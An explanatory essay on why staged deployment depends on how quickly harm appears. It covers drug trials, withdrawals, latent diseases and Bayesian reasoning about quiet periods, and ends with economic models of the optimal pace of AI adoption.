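# Delayed harm and the time between risky steps

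## Why does going step by step depend on when harm appears?

Staging means dividing an undertaking into steps so that the results of one step can inform the decision on the next. A step is any increase in exposure, scale or capability that could cause harm. For example, a doctor starts a patient on a low dose before raising it, and a manufacturer launches a product in one town before the whole country. AI developers who practise iterative deployment release a series of systems to the public so that they and society can learn from each one before the next.

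Going step by step works only if the results of each step arrive in time to guide the next. Suppose a doctor raises a patient's dose every Monday, and the injury that the drug causes takes a month to show. By the time the patient falls ill from the first dose, the doctor has given four more, raising the dose each time because the patient seemed well. Stopping then does not undo those four doses, and the injuries they cause have yet to show.

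Drug researchers face the same problem. In early trials of a cancer drug, they watch each participant for a fixed period, often 28 days, for side effects severe enough to limit the dose. In *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024) give the example of a trial that enrols one participant every seven days. When the fifth joins, the outcomes of three of the first four may still be unknown. They warn that researchers who ignore the possibility of late side effects will underestimate how toxic the drug is and choose harmful doses.

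Staging therefore protects people on two conditions. First, the feedback time (the whole period from a step to the action that stops further exposure) must be shorter than the spacing (the time between one step and the next). Second, whoever has to learn from the harm of a small step must be able to survive it.

Early aviation came close to meeting both conditions. The forum post *If a technology may introduce catastrophic risks, how do you develop it?* recounts that the Wright brothers built and tested aircraft because they had no theory good enough for working out how to control one. A fault in the controls brings an aircraft down within seconds, long before anyone builds the next one. Their rival Samuel Langley's last test ended in a crash, but he had at least held it over water.

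Policymakers seldom get feedback so quickly. The political economist Charles Lindblom thought it impracticable to analyze complicated problems fully in advance, so he recommended making small corrections instead, which he called "muddling through". *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks* points out that sparse, delayed or incomplete feedback undermines this kind of learning. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988), two political scientists who had worked for Lindblom, studied how the United States regulated five risky technologies and explained why trial and error suits environmental hazards badly. A mistake may affect the whole globe. It may also be irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it at acceptable cost. A contaminated aquifer, for example, can take centuries to recover. Evidence can also be very slow to accumulate, and persuasive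 evidence against the insecticide DDT took some twenty-five years.

But the same book contains a good counterexample to any strict reading of the timing condition. Morone and Woodhouse found that with pesticides the long lag "only slowed rather than prevented the learning process". Over about a century, American farmers and regulators moved from arsenic compounds to DDT and its relatives, and then to chemicals that break down faster, correcting errors as they noticed them. It helped that they had only about six hundred different chemicals in pesticides to watch, compared with more than sixty thousand in commercial use. Still, some orchard soils had accumulated more than forty times the natural level of arsenic by the 1920s, and Morone and Woodhouse think part of the damage may be irreversible. When feedback is slower than the steps, people can still learn, but exposure builds up in the meantime,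 so they can rely on learning this way only where the harm is survivable.

### The three lags

Feedback time is the sum of three lags. They have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

| Lag | Runs from | Runs until | Depends mainly on | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifestation lag (latency) | the step | the harm first appears | biology or physics | longer spacing, or an early indicator |
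| Recognition lag | the harm's first appearance | someone notices it and traces it to its cause | observation | follow-up, reporting, comparison with people not exposed |
| Response lag | recognition | action stops further exposure | institutions | authority to act, rules agreed beforehand |

An early indicator is a measurement, available soon after a step or before it, that serves as a proxy for a later harm. Without one, watching more carefully does not shorten the manifestation lag. For example, a drug that damages a child in the womb, as thalidomide did, may cause no visible sign of harm until birth.

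This lag varies widely. Leukaemia from chronic benzene exposure may develop within a few years, according to the review *Cancer and Environmental Xenobiotics*, while cancers from asbestos or arsenic often take several decades. Cancer researchers sometimes divide the lag into an induction period, which ends when cells turn malignant, and a latency period, which ends when the disease shows. As *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies* explains, they can rarely tell the two periods apart, and most of the literature calls the total "latency".

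The lag differs even among the side effects of a single drug. Nivolumab is a cancer drug that acts through the immune system. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* cites a pooled analysis of 576 melanoma patients given the drug, in which the median time to onset ran from 5 weeks for skin reactions to 15.1 weeks for kidney reactions. A 28-day window ends before either median, and even a 15-week window would miss about half of the kidney reactions.

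Withdrawn medicines show how long it can take to recognize harm and respond to it. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) looked up when each product went on sale, when someone first reported the kind of reaction that led to its withdrawal, and when a country first withdrew it. The median time was 8 years from launch to first report and 6 years from first report to first withdrawal. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were 4 and 3 years.

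These intervals do not match the three lags exactly. The years before the first report combine the manifestation lag with some of the recognition lag. The years after it must include more of the recognition lag as well as the response lag, since in 71 per cent of cases the best available evidence was case reports, which often leave it doubtful whether the drug caused the harm. The sample also leaves out every drug whose harm nobody has yet recognised. Still, the results are directly relevant to separating the lags, because drugs whose reactions were reported sooner did not leave the market any sooner after the report.

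Responses to harm can be very slow. The longest gap between a first reported death and a withdrawal in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* is 56 years. A death linked to the sedative phenobarbital was reported in 1929, and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1985. Part of such a delay may reflect a judgement that a useful drug was worth its risks. In other cases, the law causes the delay. Morone and Woodhouse describe how, under the American food and drug law of 1906, officials could seize an adulterated product only after it had gone on sale, and then had to prove in court that it exceeded the legal limits. Later laws moved much of the burden of proof to manufacturers and made it easier to block a pesticide.

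The lags also lengthen one another. While a harm stays hidden, people come to depend on its source, which makes them slower to act once they find out. A Senate committee made this point in the 1970s about vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make plastic. By then the industry around it accounted for 1 per cent of the American gross national product, and the committee observed that regulation would have been far less painful before manufacture began. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes environmental regulation as often "stuck in catch-up mode" for lack of confident knowledge in advance.

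### Counting the steps in flight

A simple division gives the number of steps that people take before the first one can report. If *F* is the feedback time and *S* the spacing, the number is roughly

*N* ≈ *F* / *S*.

With weekly doses and an injury that takes 30 days to appear, *F*/*S* is about 4.3, and the patient receives four more doses before the injury appears. This assumes that the doctor recognises the injury and stops at once. Any further delay adds to *F*. If the ratio is a whole number, the last of these steps falls on the day the result is due. That is why the trial with a 28-day window and weekly enrolment has three outcomes pending, not four, when the fifth participant arrives. The dose-finding paper *Using circulating tumor DNA as a novel biomarker of efficacy* gives a slower example, in which three patients join every four weeks and the researchers need twelve weeks to judge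 whether the treatment works. Two more groups have joined before the first group's result is complete, and another is due to join that day.

Making the steps smaller does not help if they become more frequent in proportion. If each step adds an amount *d*, the exposure added before anyone can judge the first step is about *d* × *F*/*S*, which is the rate of increase, *d*/*S*, multiplied by the feedback time, *F*. Halving both *d* and *S* leaves this exposure unchanged. For example, a dose that rises by 10 mg every week goes up by 40 mg in four weeks, and so does one that rises by 5 mg twice a week. The unjudged exposure shrinks only if the overall rise slows or the feedback comes sooner. Smaller steps still make the first step easier to survive, and they let someone who does wait for each result locate the harmful level more precisely.

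Overlapping steps can also lengthen the recognition lag. The patient in the opening example falls ill a day or two after the most recent dose, so that dose seems the obvious cause. A doctor who blames it may go back to the previous dose, which is also too high.

In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, the economists Liski and Salanié (2026) use the word "legacy" for the probability that past steps have already triggered a harm that has not yet appeared. Legacy depends on both the size and the timing of those steps. A rapid recent rise in greenhouse gases leaves a larger legacy than the same rise long ago, because any harm from the older rise has had more time to appear. If people stop taking new steps and no harm appears, the legacy falls.

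### Harm that waiting does not reveal

The harms discussed so far become visible with time. Some harms instead appear only above a threshold of scale or capability, and no amount of waiting below that threshold will reveal them.

Liski and Salanié imagine a skater moving away from the shore over thinning ice. The first crack triggers the catastrophe, which happens when the ice breaks. Between the two, the skater may still turn back. By standing still, the skater will eventually learn whether the ice underfoot has cracked, but not how thick the ice is farther out.

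Many real hazards combine a delay with a threshold. Liski and Salanié's example is the Greenland ice sheet, where some unknown amount of warming would greatly accelerate the melting, but only after a considerable delay. The world may have passed that point in the 1970s or may reach it in the near future. Holding the temperature steady would eventually show whether past warming had been enough, but not what another degree would do. Earlier economic models of unknown thresholds assumed that the catastrophe follows at once, so a planner who has seen no catastrophe can be certain of not having crossed the threshold. Liski and Salanié think this assumption fits most real situations "quite badly".

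Genetic engineering raised the problem of scale in the 1980s. Morone and Woodhouse reported that thousands of laboratory experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced from one organism into another, had caused no known health problems. Some observers still worried about moving from small experiments to industrial vats, and others about releasing new organisms into the environment. More years of safe laboratory work could not have answered either worry directly. Small trials can also miss a rare harm, even when there is no sharp threshold. If a side effect affects one user in ten thousand, probably none of the first hundred users will have it.

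People can therefore learn about harm in two ways. Learning over time comes from research or the passage of time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Learning by doing comes only from use, and happens faster with wider use. A pause allows time for learning over time but can slow or stop learning by doing. To learn about a harm that lies beyond a threshold, people must either take the step that crosses it, preferably in a form they can survive, or find a test or early indicator that does not require taking that step.

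### Why people dispute the wait

Economists use the term "option value of waiting" for what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known instead of committing now. That gain has to be weighed against the disadvantages of waiting, which can be large. Yin and colleagues reconstructed a trial of a drug combination for pancreatic cancer that took 75.4 weeks. If the researchers had waited for complete follow-up before each decision, the trial would have taken 162 weeks with the same number of patients.

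Raising the dose of methadone, a treatment for opioid addiction, can be dangerous if done too quickly or too slowly. The drug accumulates in the tissues, so a rapid increase in dose may produce unexpectedly high blood levels. *The Role of Risk or Contributory Death Factors in Methadone-Related Fatalities* finds that deaths occur mostly in the first week of treatment or among people outside treatment programmes. Traditional protocols therefore raise the dose to 60 mg by the third day and then hold it for five days. But the case report *Rapid Titration of Methadone for Opioid Use Disorder in the Emergency Department* argues that this schedule may take more than two weeks to reach an effective dose for people used to high-potency synthetic opioids. During those weeks, withdrawal and craving can lead a patient to return to street drugs and overdose. The report describes a faster schedule that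 was completed safely, though a single case is little evidence of how often it would be.

People now have the same argument about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, wants to delay its development to 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) replies to calls for long or indefinite delay that 170,000 people die every day, many of whom such an AI might save. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. It may make sense for a patient to wait if a safer method is coming, and in his model some delay is often worthwhile when the initial risk is high. But if safety hardly improves during the wait, the patient usually gains nothing and may die of the disease. His calculation counts only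 the interests of people already alive, and it treats the launch as one decision. When several developers compete, one that waits may also lose its lead.

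## What does a quiet period after a step prove?

If nobody reports harm for a while after a step, that is some evidence that the step was harmless. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of any harm would have shown by then. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate it exactly.

### One step

Suppose that one step in five is harmful, and the harm takes two years on average to show. Out of 1,000 steps, 200 are harmful and 800 are not. After two years, about 126 of the 200 have shown harm. That leaves 874 quiet steps, of which 74 are harmful. The chance that a quiet step is harmful has fallen from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent.

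To write this generally, let *p* be the prior, which is the probability that the step was harmful before any evidence comes in. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of harms that show by time *t* (a different quantity from the feedback time, *F*, in the previous section). A harmless step always stays quiet, and a harmful one stays quiet with probability 1 − *F*(*t*). The total probability of silence is (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *F*(*t*)), which simplifies to 1 − *pF*(*t*). Dividing the harmful part by this total gives

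P(harmful, given silence until *t*) = *p*(1 − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *pF*(*t*)).

The example assumes exponential latency, which means that a hidden harm is as likely to appear next month as in any later month, provided it is still hidden when that month begins. If the mean latency is *m*, then *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*). With a prior of 20 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Silence so far | Chance of harm, mean latency 2 years | Chance of harm, mean latency 20 years |
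| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 16% | 20% |
| 2 years | 8% | 18% |
| 6 years | 1% | 16% |
| 20 years | under 0.01% | 8% |

Two years without visible harm after a step are good evidence against harms that usually appear within that time, but almost no evidence against harms that usually take twenty years to appear.

Medical statisticians use the same formula, with relapse in place of harm, to judge whether a patient is cured. Their "mixture cure models" assume that some patients will never relapse and that the rest eventually will. Cipriani, Alfò and Signorelli (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction in Mixture Cure Models*, use the formula to calculate the chance that a patient who has not relapsed so far is still at risk.

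### A series of steps

Suppose people take a long series of steps at regular intervals. Each step has an independent 5 per cent chance of triggering harm, the harm takes two years on average to appear, and none has appeared so far.

To calculate the legacy (the chance that harm is already on its way), take each step separately and find the chance that it was harmless, given how long it has been quiet. From the formula above, that chance is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *pF*(*t*)). Because the steps are independent, the chance that all of them were harmless is the product of these terms, and the legacy is whatever remains:

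legacy = 1 − ∏ (1 − *p*) / (1 − *pF*(*kS*)), for *k* = 0, 1, 2, …

Here *S* is the spacing, and *k* counts backwards from the newest step, for which *k* = 0.

If steps come every six months, the newest has the full 5 per cent chance of being harmful, and the three before it have chances of 3.9, 3.1 and 2.4 per cent. Combining these with the chances for all earlier steps gives a legacy of about 21 per cent. If steps come every four years, the chances are 5, 0.7 and 0.1 per cent, and the legacy is about 6 per cent.

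| Spacing | Legacy just after a step | Legacy just before the next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 21% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 8% |
| 2 years | 8% | 3% |
| 4 years | 6% | 1% |

The last column is more useful for deciding whether to go on. At four-year spacing, delayed harm from the earlier steps is almost ruled out by the time the next step is due. At six-month spacing, the decision-maker takes each new step with a one-in-six chance that harm is already on its way. If the six-monthly steps stopped and two more quiet years passed, the legacy would fall from 21 to about 8 per cent. Liski and Salanié make a similar calculation for exposure that rises continuously.

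This calculation holds the risk of each step fixed at 5 per cent, which becomes hard to believe as the quiet series grows. If each step did carry that risk, the chance that sixty in a row were all harmless would be less than 5 per cent. Someone who had seen sixty old steps pass quietly should conclude that the risk per step is probably lower. But only steps old enough for any harm to have appeared can support this conclusion, and it applies to the next step only if that step resembles the earlier ones and crosses no new threshold.

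Aviation shows how a quiet period can justify a larger next step. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers how regulators could trust the software of a new type of aircraft. The type may make a hundred million flights or more over its lifetime, but flight tests before certification might provide only a thousand. No test programme could support a forecast of failure-free operation over so many flights. Regulators can instead ask for enough confidence to cover the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure then add to the evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this method, called "confidence bootstrapping", for self-driving vehicles. The method suits failures that appear during the flight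 or drive. If failures took years to appear, six months without one would justify very little expansion.

### When use keeps growing

Growth in use makes a record look cleaner than it is, because most of the exposure is recent. Suppose that use of a product doubles every *D* months and that harm takes *L* months to show. Total exposure to date also doubles every *D* months, so *L* months ago it was 2^(−*L*/*D*) of what it is today. All the exposure since then is too recent to have shown any harm. As a share of the total, it is

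1 − 2^(−*L*/*D*).

With a latency of eight months and use that doubles every six months, the share is 60 per cent. It stays at 60 per cent for as long as that growth continues, so it is the same for a product that has been on sale for ten years as for one that has been on sale for two. Slower growth would lower the share, to 21 per cent if use doubled every two years.

Epidemiologists face this problem when they estimate how deadly a new disease is. Early in an outbreak, many of the patients who will die are still alive, so dividing deaths by cases gives a figure that is too low. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, give the example of an epidemic that doubles every two weeks and where deaths enter the records three weeks after cases. Dividing deaths by cases then understates the death rate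 by a factor of about 2.8.

The error is somewhat smaller when the delay varies from patient to patient, because some deaths come early. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* gives an example based on Ebola, with a doubling time of 20 days and an exponentially distributed delay averaging 9 days between notification and death. The simple calculation is 24 per cent too low in this example. It would be 27 per cent too low if every death came exactly 9 days after notification.

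Researchers who know the growth rate and the delay can correct for both. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2009) tests such a correction on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong. The corrected fatality estimate for 27 March was 18.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 10.5 to 28.1, and the final figure was 17.2 per cent. The correction scales up the deaths seen so far, so it is no use when there have been none.

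### Unknown latency and long tails

All these calculations assume that the time harm takes to show is known, but with a new technology it often isn't. Suppose again that a step has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, but that the mean latency is equally likely to be two years or twenty. After six quiet years, the chance that the step is harmful is 9 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the mean latency were known to be two years. Six more quiet years reduce the 9 per cent only to 6 per cent, because if the step is harmful, there is already a 94 per cent chance after the first six years that the mean latency is twenty years.

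Medical researchers who estimate cure rates have the same difficulty. When a study ends, they cannot tell cured patients from those who have yet to relapse, so a short study overstates the share who are cured. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, propose treating follow-up as long enough when, for example, fewer than 1 per cent of all eventual relapses are still to come. If the delay before relapse were exponentially distributed, that would take about 9 years with a mean delay of 2 years, and about 92 years with a mean of 20. Their statistical test of whether a study meets this standard requires the researcher to choose a time after which a relapse would be almost impossible. It also requires data from patients who have already relapsed, and there are no equivalent data for a catastrophe that has never happened.

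Knowing the typical latency is not enough either, because the slowest cases may take far longer. For example, two harms could have the same median latency of two years, but one could have exponential latency and the other a long tail, with the share still hidden after *t* years equal to 1/(1 + *t*/2). If the prior probability of each harm is 20 per cent, twenty quiet years reduce it to about 0.02 per cent for the first and 2 per cent for the second.

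Some diseases can take this long to appear. Kuru is a fatal brain disease that spread in Papua New Guinea when people ate the bodies of dead relatives at funeral feasts, a practice that had effectively ended by the late 1950s. *A clinical study of kuru patients with long incubation periods* (Collinge, Whitfield and colleagues, 2008) reports 11 patients found between 1996 and 2004, some of whom had carried the infection for more than 50 years. The shortest known incubation period was about five years.

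Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) is a related illness that people caught from cattle infected with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Britain has had 178 cases and none since 2016. Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, put the chance of no further cases at 48 per cent and the expected number at 2.7. The previous forecast, from 2010, had a median of 390, though its highest figures depended on infected people without symptoms spreading the disease to others. The quiet years have therefore been informative, but the forecast still depends on how likely very long incubation periods are assumed to be. When Roberts and colleagues used a distribution with a heavier tail, the expected number rose from 2.7 to 6.6.

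They are cautious because susceptibility to the disease depends on a gene. All but one of the patients with a definite diagnosis and a genetic test had the same variant, which about 40 per cent of people of European ancestry carry. The model gives an average incubation period of 12 years for people with this variant. Everyone else may be much less susceptible, or may take decades longer to fall ill, so the end of the epidemic among people with the variant is weak evidence about what will happen to the rest.

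### When nobody is looking

The formula for a single step also assumes that people notice every harm that appears. If they notice only a fraction *c* and never notice the rest, *cF*(*t*) replaces *F*(*t*). If *c* is 10 per cent and the prior is 20 per cent, the chance of harm never falls below 18 per cent, however long the silence lasts. *Missing data as data* gives an everyday comparison: burglary is probably rare in a city where 99 per cent of residents report that they have had none, but it is much harder to tell if only 10 per cent have reported.

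Published research has similar gaps. *Meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical studies with antisense oligonucleotide therapies* (2026), a review of drugs that act on genetic messages, notes that when a study does not mention a side effect, it is often unclear whether no cases occurred or no one reported them. The reviewers therefore counted only studies that reported on the side effect in question. Drug-safety analysts sometimes allow for under-reporting by multiplying the number of known cases by up to ten, according to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*. This does not help when there are no known cases, because the result is still zero.

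Missed cases matter for vCJD too, since British doctors now carry out fewer autopsies. If doctors missed four earlier cases among people without the common gene variant, and the tail is also heavy, Roberts and colleagues' expected number of future cases rises to 17.9.

### Harms too rare for the sample

Even with perfect surveillance and no delay, a small group of people may escape a rare harm by luck. If each person has a chance *h* of being harmed, the probability that all *n* escape is (1 − *h*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *h* is about 3/*n*. This gives the "rule of three", which says that if none of *n* people has suffered the harm, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) urged surgeons to learn the rule and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

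*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* applies the rule of three to an inhaled painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. That still allows for as many as 2,400 cases among a million patients. The limit assumes that the researchers have followed every patient long enough for the harm to appear. If use had been doubling every six months and the harm took eight months to show, only about 500 of the 1,250 would have been followed for long enough, and the limit would rise to 6 per 1,000. Some drug trials use similar reasoning to give partial weight to patients whose follow-up is incomplete.

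Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using an upper limit as a best estimate, in order to be cautious, can backfire in later decisions. They recommend a Bayesian calculation with a prior that reflects everything already known. The choice of prior matters a good deal when no harm has been observed. After 1,250 patients without harm, the uniform prior gives a risk to the next patient of about 1 in 1,250, and the Jeffreys prior gives about half that, though both are commonly used to represent knowing nothing in advance.

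AI developers have the same problem when they test a model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result on 520 prompts should shift the odds between a given rate of harmful answers and half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the clean result cuts its odds about fourteenfold, which is strong evidence. If it is 1 in 1,000, the odds fall by less than a quarter, and if it is 1 in 100,000, they hardly change. Kaur works for a security company's research lab, but anyone can check the arithmetic. A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. In a hypothetical example, a test that provokes harm from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones provides as much evidence in one clean run as about 4,400 ordinary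 prompts do at the 1-in-1,000 rate.

The rule of three applies to a harm that somebody has thought to look for. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next use of an AI system will produce a kind of failure that testers have not seen before. They build on a 1953 method by the statistician Good, which estimates the chance of meeting a new species from the share of sightings whose species has been seen only once. If many kinds of failure have turned up only once, there are probably more to find. Their version gives an upper limit on this chance that holds even if developers check it repeatedly and stop testing as soon as it looks low enough. But testers must judge from each output whether the system has failed, so they would record a failure as a success if its harm appeared months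 later.

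## When is it worth waiting before the next step?

A quiet period is evidence against harm, but how long to wait also depends on how much people would gain from the next step if it is safe, how much they would lose if it is harmful, and what they give up by waiting.

### The value of deciding later

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, analysed the decision to develop an area of wild land when development is irreversible. Preserving the land leaves the choice open, and people may later learn how much the wild land is worth to them. Arrow and Fisher showed that this chance to learn gives preservation an extra value, which they called "quasi-option value". This value exists even for a planner who has no dislike of risk and cares only about the average outcome.

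Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by studying a plan to build a motorway around Paris through public forests. Planners often simplify such a problem by replacing each uncertain quantity with its expected value, the probability-weighted average of its possible values. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions more often than they should. He called this the "irreversibility effect".

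Dixit and Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. In one of their examples, which also appears in the lecture slides *TIØ 1*, a factory costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

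If the owner builds now, the expected profit is $600. If the owner waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the expected profit in today's money is $773. The option to wait is therefore worth $173. A planner who used Henry's shortcut would assume the future price will be its average of $200, calculate a profit of $600, and build too soon.

Waiting a year and then building whatever happens would be worth $545, so the delay alone costs about $55. Being able to avoid building if the price falls is worth about $227. Dixit and Pindyck's $173 is this gain minus the cost of the delay, while Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value corresponds to the full $227.

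Waiting has this value only if information arrives during the wait and could change the decision. Suppose that next year's price will be either $250 or $150. The factory would make a small profit even at $150, so the owner would build in either case. A year's wait would lose $55 and gain nothing. A year's wait would also gain nothing if the news about the price were due in five years instead of one. And if the owner could sell an unwanted factory for what it cost, there would be little reason to wait for the news.

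The irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*. Waiting can also have irreversible consequences, as when a patient dies before an operation, and then neither acting nor waiting keeps every option open.

### How latency changes the best wait

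Suppose someone has taken one step and is considering another of the same kind, so either both are harmful or neither is. The next step gains 10 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is harmful, and the prior probability of harm is 20 per cent. Taking it immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so if there were nothing more to learn, it would be best never to take it.

But the earlier step may reveal whether such steps are harmful. Suppose that its harm, if any, has exponential latency with a mean of *L* years, and that the decision-maker waits *w* years. If harm has appeared by then, the decision-maker abandons the next step and gains nothing. Otherwise the step goes ahead. There is then an 80 per cent chance overall that it goes ahead safely, and a chance of 0.2e^(−*w*/*L*) that it goes ahead although it is harmful. If gains and losses count for 5 per cent less with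 each year of delay, the plan is worth

*V*(*w*) = e^(−0.05*w*) (8 − 20e^(−*w*/*L*)).

The table shows the wait at which the plan breaks even, the wait at which it is most valuable, and, for comparison, the value of a fixed two-year pause.

| Mean latency | Wait to break even | Best wait | Value of best wait | Value of a two-year wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 12 weeks | 1.3 years | 7.4 | 7.2 |
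| 2 years | 1.8 years | 6.6 years | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| 20 years | 18 years | 32 years | 0.8 | −9.1 |

The longer harm takes to appear, the longer the wait should be, because a given period without visible harm is weaker evidence of safety. If the next step would gain 10 without harm and lose 100 with it, the step is worth taking only once the chance of harm has fallen below 1 in 11. Starting from a 20 per cent chance, this takes a little over nine-tenths of the mean latency with no sign of harm, however long that latency is.

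Waiting beyond the break-even point is worthwhile as long as the harm another year prevents exceeds the value lost to delay. With a mean latency of two years, a third year of waiting prevents an expected loss of about 2.9, and the value lost to delay is only about 0.03 because the step is worth so little at that stage. An eighth year would prevent a loss of about 0.2, but the value lost to delay would be nearly 0.4.

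Waiting is worth less when harm takes longer to appear. With a mean latency of 20 years, the best plan postpones the step for 32 years, which removes 80 per cent of the step's present value. Even after that wait, a fifth of harmful steps would still look safe. The plan is worth 0.8, only slightly better than giving up the step. Pausing for two years and then taking the step would be much worse than giving it up.

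A longer latency can make the best wait shorter. If the prior probability of harm were 2 per cent instead of 20, going at once would be worth 7.8. The best wait would be about eight months with a mean latency of three months, and 1.6 years with a mean latency of two years. With a mean latency of 20 years, it would be best to go at once, because a year's wait would reveal too little to justify the delay. Slow harm therefore strengthens the case for whichever decision the prior already favours. It makes a temporary refusal nearly permanent when the prior is against going, and it can remove the reason to wait when the prior favours going.

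These results assume that the steps are alike, with no new threshold between them. They also assume that the gain remains available, though a rival might take it first. Finally, they count the loss in full on the day of the step, however long the harm takes to appear. If the decision-maker also discounted the harm at 5 per cent for each year until it appeared, a mean latency of 20 years would halve the expected loss and reduce the best wait from 32 years to 18. Whether to discount in this way is partly an ethical question, since the people who suffer a slow harm may not be those who gained from the step.

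### Learning that comes with time

In the example, one step is already under way, and evidence about it builds up whether or not anyone takes another. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make a similar assumption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* for a whole economy deciding how fast to adopt a technology such as generative AI.

Each sector of the model economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. There is some probability that the new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses, an event called a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after a random, exponentially distributed delay. Every sector using the new technology then suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

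A planner who wants the best average outcome should let a sector adopt the technology when

extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (loss if the sector is stuck).

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss covers all the years the sector would spend with the harmful technology instead of the old one. More sectors meet the condition as years without a disaster reduce *μ* and as the new technology improves, with the least dangerous sectors adopting first. Adoption is therefore gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up once a disaster has become unlikely.

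To illustrate how slow adoption could be, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of a disaster at 20 per cent and its mean arrival time at 20 years. They assume that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. Output grows by 2 per cent a year with the old technology. Full adoption takes about 40 years if output grows by 2.6 per cent a year with the new one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

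A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. It does more damage when people misuse it, and because it brings faster growth, more of the benefit lies in the distant future, where a short delay now makes little difference. Adoption should start sooner but then proceed more slowly. By their formula, the first sector adopts the faster-growing technology after about 9 years, compared with about 18 for the slower-growing one. But after 30 years, only about 14 per cent of sectors should be using the faster-growing technology, compared with 29 per cent for the other.

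The result also holds only when the damage is large. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth justifies faster adoption when the damage in a sector would be smaller than the output the sector gets from the new technology.

Private firms in this economy would adopt the technology too quickly, because each counts only the damage it suffers itself. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media company. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems, but the government would need to know a great deal about the damage in each. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler rule that bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a certain date.

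The calculation depends heavily on inputs that Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge are very uncertain. For instance, they get the 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They also assume that society learns about a disaster at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But they acknowledge that early use may help people learn, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

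### Learning that comes with use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes the opposite, that people learn about harm only by using the technology. This assumption changes the best rate of adoption.

His model has two periods. In each, a planner chooses how widely to use AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (everywhere). Full use brings a benefit *b* per period. With probability *μ*, AI is harmful and full use also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out by the end of the first period equals the level of use, so full use always reveals whether AI is harmful.

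Suppose first that the planner can withdraw AI at the end of the first period. Using it everywhere and continuing only if it proves harmless is worth

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*,

where *δ* is the weight the planner gives to the second period. This is positive when

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*).

Gans's January 2024 draft prints the denominator as *d* − *δb*, but the expression for the value in its proof gives *d* + *δb*. With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9, the proof's denominator implies that the planner should adopt AI if the probability of harm is below 39 per cent, while the printed one raises that threshold to 61 per cent.

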